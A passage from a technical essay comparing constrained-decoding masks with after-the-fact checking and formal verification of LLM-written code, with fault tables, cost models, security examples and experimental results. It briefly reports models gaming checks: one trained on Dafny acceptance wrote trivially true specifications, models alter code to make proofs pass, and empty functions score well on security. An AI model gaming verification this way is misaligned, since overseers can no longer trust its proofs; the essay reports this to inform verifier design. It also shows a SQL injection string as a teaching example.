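Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't let customers change token probabilities, so customers can't apply a mask. Anyone can put an error message in a prompt, so generative compilation works with Claude, GPT and Gemini through their public interfaces, as long as the text arrives while the model is writing it. Zhou and colleagues' system doesn't need token probabilities either, but they used only open-weight models because closed ones don't let a user delete the last statement and resume from there.

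### Training on the verifier's verdict

Developers can also train the model on a verifier's results, so that it needs fewer corrections later. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* describes a reward based on the share of proof obligations a program meets, with a bonus for a complete proof and penalties for changing the contract or assuming what the model should prove. After training, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote verified programs for 93.5% of held-out Dafny tasks, up from 66.1%. Training with a pass-or-fail reward reached only 71.0%, because when every attempt at a task fails, all get the same reward and the model learns nothing. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) had a model invent new contracts to make up for a shortage of training tasks, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model only on solutions that Verus accepted. On MBPP tasks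 that weren't used in training, its success rate on a single attempt was 25.3%, compared with 11.0% for the same training without invented contracts. The contract must stay fixed while the model solves the task. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model that was rewarded when Dafny accepted its specifications for existing code learned to write weak ones that were trivially true.

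## Which errors each approach catches, and what each costs

Suppose someone plants eight faults in the `average` function, one at a time, and runs five checkers on each version. The grammar mask enforces C's syntax. The type mask adds rules about declarations and types, as Mündler and colleagues' checker does for TypeScript. The solver-backed mask is AGDecode, which Maghera and colleagues designed to block null pointers, uninitialized variables and division by zero. The bounded model checker checks for the errors that C's rules define, using a harness that tries arrays of zero to three elements. The deductive verifier is given the contract from section 1 and all the invariants it needs.

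| Fault | Grammar mask | Type mask | Solver-backed mask | Bounded model checker | Deductive verifier with a full contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| missing `)` in the `for` line | yes, at the next token | yes, at the next token | yes, at the next token | yes, on reading the file | yes, on reading the file |
| undeclared variable `idx` | no | yes, partway through the name | yes, if someone adds a rule for names | yes, on reading the file | yes, on reading the file |
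| division when `n` is 0 | no | no | yes, at the divisor | yes, with the empty array | yes, at any call that could pass 0 |
| `i <= n` reads past the end | no | no | no | yes, if it tries enough loop passes | yes, at `a[i]` |
| 32-bit `sum` overflows | no | no | no | yes, with two large elements | yes, at the addition |
| loop starts at `i = 1` | no | no | no | only if the harness checks the result | yes, at the start of the loop |
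| body is `return a[0];` and the contract is too weak to exclude it | no | no | no | not the wrong result, only the read of `a[0]` in the empty array | no |
| user wanted −1.5 rounded down to −2 | no | no | no | no | no |

From left to right, each checker works with more information. A grammar describes only which symbols can follow which. The type mask also keeps a list of declarations, and AGDecode tracks the values that variables might hold. The model checker also uses the array's size and the limits of an `int`. Only the verifier has a statement of the right answer, so only it reliably catches the loop that skips an element.

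In the last two faults, the contract doesn't capture what the user wants, and none of the five tools has access to that information. Testing the contract on wrong answers would expose the weak postcondition. The easiest way to find the rounding mistake is to ask the user what the average of −1 and −2 should be.

In the table, the verifier catches every fault that a mask catches, because a constraint checker also works on finished text. The software can feed it the program one token at a time and see whether it rejects any. Many rules that a verifier can check, however, are useless as masks. Masking is therefore justified only if it saves time or money, or if it gets a valid program from a model that seldom writes one unaided.

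Better masks could catch some of the errors that current ones miss. A solver-backed mask with a model of memory could block the read past the end when the loop closes. But even a perfect mask with the full contract usually couldn't catch the loop that starts at 1 until the semicolon after `return sum / n`.

The table omits false alarms, which each method can produce. The model checker reports a division by zero for the empty array even if no caller passes one. The verifier rejects the correct `long long` version until someone adds a limit on `sum` to the invariant. A type mask for C would avoid the TypeScript checker's problem, since C requires a function to be declared before it is called. It would have trouble with macros instead, because a macro can expand into almost any text.

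### Security flaws

Memory errors are the security flaws most like the faults in the table. Livshits proposes hard rules that force certain defenses into the code, such as a bounds check before each array access. In `average`, the model would have to write `if (i < n)` before `a[i]`. The loop with `i <= n` would then make one extra pass without reading outside the array. A rule about the shape of the code needs no solver, but it would also allow `if (i <= n)`, which has the same shape and doesn't prevent the out-of-bounds read.

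SQL injection needs a different rule. In this Python code, `name` comes from a web form:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

If a visitor enters `' OR '1'='1`, the upper line returns every user in the database, because the visitor's text becomes part of the query. The lower line sends the name separately from the query, so the database treats it only as a name. A grammar mask can enforce the safe form by requiring the first argument of `db.execute` to be a plain quoted string, allowing a comma or a parenthesis after the closing quote but not ` +`. The model could still bypass this rule by writing `run = db.execute` and then calling `run`. The rule also forbids harmless code that assembles a query from fixed pieces.

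Livshits sees a general obstacle to checking code as a model writes it from left to right. If the code so far hasn't cleaned the visitor's input, later code still might, so a checker can't yet call the program insecure. He therefore has higher hopes for diffusion models, which generate the whole program together. The obstacle is often smaller for injection, because the harm happens at the database call, and cleaning the input later in the same function can't prevent it. The obstacle still matters when a function receives text from a caller that the model hasn't written yet, since the caller might clean the text first.

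Missing authorization leaves no trace in the code at all:

```python
def delete_invoice(user, invoice_id):
    db.execute("DELETE FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", (invoice_id,))
```

This function is grammatical, has the right types and is safe from injection, but it lets any user delete anyone's invoice. Whether that is a flaw depends on who should be allowed to delete invoices, and neither Python nor the database contains that information.

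| Flaw | What a mask can do | What a check of the finished program can do | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| memory error | require a bounds check before each access | prove that each access stays in bounds | little beyond the rules of C |
| SQL injection | require a fixed query text | trace input from the web form to the query | a list of dangerous calls |
| missing authorization | require a permission check before certain calls | prove that only permitted users reach those calls | who may do what in this application |

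Livshits supports his case for local rules with PatchDB, a collection of security patches in which most fixes are one or two lines long. That is good evidence that models could write the fixes easily, but weaker evidence about detecting the flaws. The fix for `delete_invoice` is also a line or two, but a checker can't detect that it is missing until someone has written down the policy. Then either kind of checker can enforce it.

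Experiments on masking for security began with small models. Livshits describes an earlier technique, prefix tuning, which trains a small addition to a model to steer it toward secure code. With CodeGen, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of secure programs from 59% to 92%. But *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) criticizes such research for mostly ignoring whether the secure code was also correct. An empty function has no vulnerabilities, so a model can get a high security score by writing code that does nothing.

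In *SoK*, a review of secure code generation, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that constrained decoding could outperform such steering without special training data, even when the code had to be both secure and correct. They say the main limit of constrained decoding is that someone must be able to express the rule in terms of tokens. The benchmark in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* covers 34 kinds of weakness, but not missing authorization.

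In their tests, Patir and colleagues found programs that appeared to follow the relevant security principle but were still open to attack. A mask that requires a particular defense could allow such programs too. For example, a rule might require the code to convert a file path to its standard form before opening the file, and the model could satisfy it by converting the path and then opening the original path.

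Checks after generation can use evidence that is unavailable to a mask, such as a crash during fuzzing or a successful attack. Patir and colleagues note that these methods take a lot of computation and find only what their tools and tests cover. If a static analyzer reports nothing, the code may still contain an exploitable flaw.

### When masking is cheaper than trying again

A simple model shows when a mask saves time. Suppose each token has the same chance *p* of breaking the rule, whatever the other tokens are. A draft of *N* tokens obeys the rule with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so a model that writes whole drafts until one passes needs 1 / (1 − *p*)ᴺ drafts on average. A masked model needs one draft, but each token takes longer by some fraction *m*. Masking is faster if

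*m* < 1 / (1 − *p*)ᴺ − 1.

For a program of 1,000 tokens this gives:

| Chance that a token breaks the rule | Drafts that pass | Average number of drafts | Most that masking may add to the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 5% | 20.2 | 1,918% |
| 0.001 | 37% | 2.72 | 172% |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 1.11 | 10.5% |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 1.01 | 1.0% |

A program's chance of passing depends as much on its length as on the model's error rate. A model that breaks the rule once in 10,000 tokens on average passes 90% of the time on a 1,000-token program, but only 37% of the time on a 10,000-token program.

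The calculation assumes that the mask is exact and that the masked model always finishes, both of which favor masking. It also assumes that checking a draft takes no time, which favors checking afterward. If a draft takes 20 seconds to write and one second to compile, then at the lowest error rate in the table masking could add about 6% to the writing time and still break even, mostly because it would skip the compiler.

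Independence is the least realistic assumption, since errors concentrate on hard tasks. Suppose the model gets nine of ten tasks right 99.9% of the time and the tenth only 10% of the time. Its average pass rate is 91%, which would mean 1.10 drafts per task if every task had that rate. The true average is 1.90, because the hard task needs an average of ten drafts. A mask would therefore be worth more on a mixed set of tasks than the table indicates, if the checker covers the code those tasks need.

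The comparison also assumes that the software completes a bad draft before discarding it. At an error rate of 0.001, writing whole drafts takes about 2,720 tokens per valid program. If the software checks every token and starts again at the first error, it takes about 1,720. If it checks after each line of ten tokens and rewrites only that line, it takes about 1,010, which is 1% more than a mask needs. This last estimate is optimistic, because a model often repeats its mistake, and the mistake may have begun on an earlier line. Still, rewriting one line at a time saves most of the tokens that a mask would, without changing the model's probabilities.

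In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, masking for the game language sLua slowed generation to about 40% of its normal speed, so it saves time only if fewer than 40% of unmasked drafts would pass. In Mündler and colleagues' tests, the TypeScript checker added 39% to the median time on HumanEval. When Biagiola and colleagues ran the same six models without constraints at a temperature of 1, between 83.3% and 97.6% of the programs compiled. By the formula, masking would save time only if it added less than 2.5% to 20% to generation time, depending on the model, so writing another draft would have been faster for all six.

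The slowdown from masking also depends on the model's size, because a checker takes about as long for a large model as for a small one, while the large model spends more time on each token. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) tested three DeepSeek Coder models on filling in missing pieces of code. Masking added 320% to the time per token for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 100% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20% for the 33-billion-parameter model. The added time is justified only if the smallest model would otherwise fail on more than three-quarters of its drafts, or the largest on more than about one in six. However, large models also make fewer mistakes for masking to prevent.

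Masking is more worthwhile when the grammar engine is fast (some take only microseconds per mask) or when the language is unfamiliar to the model. Only 13% of gpt-oss-20b's unmasked programs compiled in Bython, a variant of Python with braces, so masking could have made each program take seven times as long and still been no slower than regenerating unmasked programs until one compiled.

Security rules fall in between. Livshits cites a study in which models wrote vulnerable Python between 9.8% and 42.1% of the time. At those rates, with a perfect security checker, getting a safe program would take an average of 1.1 to 1.7 drafts, so a mask could slow generation by 11% to 73% before it took longer than redrafting. No such checker exists, but the range suggests that a fast mask for even a few common flaws could be worthwhile.

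Someone who needs `average` to meet its contract still has to prove that it does. A mask can only reduce the number of drafts that reach the verifier with no chance of passing.

### Rules for a language, contracts for a program

A type mask for TypeScript has to be written only once, and it then serves every TypeScript program within its coverage, while a contract serves one function. If the mask took 2,000 hours to write and a contract takes 15 minutes, the mask would take as long as 8,000 contracts. A large company could quickly exceed that number. The mask can't replace the contracts, though, because no set of type rules can define an average.

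The mask's rules also require more than one round of work per language, because they have to be updated as the language changes. The Netflix team that built sLua had to describe 55 game functions to its checker and write special parsers for the two kinds of script in the game. It also wrote 14 example scripts by hand for the prompts. Maghera and colleagues warn that a full set of safety rules is complex to write and easy to get wrong.

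Verification used to require people to write invariants and similar annotations as well as contracts. *DafnyPro* (2026) describes writing these annotations by hand as tedious work that takes expertise. Models now do much of this work, but they need supervision because they sometimes alter the code to make the proof go through. DafnyPro uses Dafny's parser to reject any answer that changes the program.

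In the ten-step workflow of *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), Claude Code drafts the specification, program, invariants and proof. A person reviews what Claude is about to prove and suggests a direction when the proof needs one. Even when each proof obligation passes by itself, the solver can still fail on the complete program under Dafny's normal settings.

Livshits doubts that developers will do even this much. One of his examples is Astrogator, a system that compares a model's code with a formal query that the user can read and confirm. On 1,260 programs for 21 tasks, it verified 83% of the correct code and identified 92% of the incorrect code. A person therefore has to review about one in six of the correct programs, and Livshits expects people who are used to clicking "accept all changes" to do it badly. His doubt is reasonable for casual programming, but it applies less to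 a library that thousands of other programs use, where an hour spent on a contract is easy to justify.

Proofs also need upkeep when programs change. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) took 334 valid Lean proofs written by language models, rewrote the programs they were about, and checked the same proofs again. Some no longer passed. In one case, moving part of a program into a helper function broke the benchmark's own reference proof, while a proof by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B still passed. When a proof breaks, a model can try to write another, and the contract doesn't need to change if the function's job hasn't.

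A stable contract can save work. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a data compression program in Lean with a proof that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. AI agents repeatedly rewrote the program to make it faster, and Lean checked the proof after every change. Because one short property covered every version, the agents could try risky optimizations without a person reading each one, and each version took very little human work. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of data in 4.57 seconds and a Rust program took 5.77, though other libraries were faster than both. A mask couldn't have enforced the property, because it depends on how the whole compressor and decompressor work together.

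### Experiments that tried both on the same tasks

A few experiments have applied one rule to the same tasks in both ways. In the TypeScript tests of Biagiola and colleagues, the alternative to the mask was to let the model finish and then run the compiler. These are their HumanEval results at a temperature of 1 for three of the six models:

| Model | Compiled, checked afterwards | Compiled, type mask | Passed tests, checked afterwards | Passed tests, type mask |
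|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 83.3% | 87.6% | 28.5% | 26.6% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 85.5% | 92.0% | 40.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 97.2% | 94.2% | 81.5% | 74.7% |

The mask helped the two weaker models write code that compiled, but it hindered the stronger one. None of the three models passed more tests with it. The mask did enforce its rule. Excluding programs that ran out of time or tokens, only 0.69% of the output generated with it was invalid.

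Each method had only one draft in this comparison, which favors the mask. If a second unmasked draft from Gemma 2 2B had the same chance of compiling as its first, about 97% of tasks would have at least one program that compiled, compared with 87.6% with the mask. The real figure would be lower, because both drafts tend to fail on hard tasks.

The sLua experiment did allow retries. When a script failed to parse, the model received an error message giving the location of the error and what the parser had expected next. Unmasked models mostly failed because they used nonexistent variables or got the syntax wrong. When both could retry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet without a mask produced slightly more top-rated sets of scripts than Qwen with one. Since the models were different, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the mask, but it does show that a better model with ordinary error messages can match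 a weaker one with a mask.

Chen and colleagues ran the fairest of these tests, giving both methods the same number of tokens. On three of their four small languages, MeMoDecode, which checks early, produced a valid output somewhat more often than the method of writing whole outputs and keeping a valid one.

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues compared early compiler errors with late ones, but they didn't include a mask for Rust. Existing masks cover only syntax or a restricted set of type rules, and outsiders can't access token probabilities for three of the seven models in the study.

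All these experiments concern rules that a compiler, a parser or a constraint solver can check, and none compares a mask with a deductive verifier or a proof assistant. A useful start would be to give two systems the same model, the same computing time and the 77 C tasks on which Maghera and colleagues tested AGDecode. One system would run AGDecode. The other would let the model write freely, check each program with ESBMC and return any counterexamples to the model. Counting the programs that pass their tests and avoid the three faults AGDecode targets would show which system produces more usable code per hour.

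### What has to be right, and what a recipient can recheck

A masked program obeys the rule only if the constraint checker has the right rules and no bugs, and the decoding software applies the mask at every step. The program must also have reached the end token and not been edited since. If another company hosts the model, the user has to trust that company for all of this. With a verifier, the user doesn't have to trust the model or its host, but does have to trust the verifier, the contract, and whatever connects the checked code to the running program, such as a compiler.

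This idea is much older than language models. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) traces it to work from the 1990s, including the proof-carrying code of Necula, and sums it up as checking the producer's evidence instead of trusting the producer. Proof-carrying code works like this:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only its own memory.
2. The supplier sends a program together with a proof that the program obeys the policy.
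3. The recipient's software works out, from the program it received, which formulas must be true for the program to be safe.
4. A small checker confirms that the supplied proof establishes those formulas.
5. The recipient runs the program.

The supplier does much more work than the recipient. To prove that `average` stays inside its array, the supplier has to find a suitable invariant, and a model might need dozens of attempts. The recipient gets the invariant with the program and only has to check that it holds at the start, still holds after each pass through the loop, and keeps *i* in range. Many problems are harder to solve than to check. For example, finding the factors of a large number can take years, but multiplying them to check the answer takes a moment.

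Step 3 protects the recipient against tampering. If someone changes `i < n` to `i <= n` after the supplier has written the proof, the formulas change and the old proof no longer fits. If an altered program still passes, it still obeys the policy, and the recipient is as safe as before. However, the policy may not require correct results. A version of `average` that always returns 0 would still satisfy a policy that only requires the program to read its own memory and no other.

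When an AI agent supplies the proof, the recipient should also check that it proves the right statement. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) describes an audit that does this for proofs in Rocq. The audit confirms that the agent hasn't changed the lemma, that Rocq accepts the file, and that the proof contains only commands that advance or inspect it. Because the audit doesn't examine the finished proof object directly, its users have to trust several components besides Rocq's kernel, including the audit script, which nobody has verified yet.

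Masked decoding gives the recipient nothing comparable to check. A C function that a model wrote under a grammar mask looks the same as one it wrote without the mask. The host could sign a statement that the mask was on, but the signature would prove only who made the statement.

When a rule is easy to check, the recipient can parse or compile the program, or run the sLua checker over the finished script, without trusting anyone's account of how the model wrote it. When a rule takes a lot of computation to check and the program comes without a proof, the recipient has to repeat the solver's search, which may time out.

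The recipient also can't tell what the mask blocked. When the TypeScript checker blocked `isPalindrome` and Gemma wrote `isNaN` instead, the program compiled. Checking its types again would find no errors, and only tests or a contract would show that the function no longer counts palindromes.
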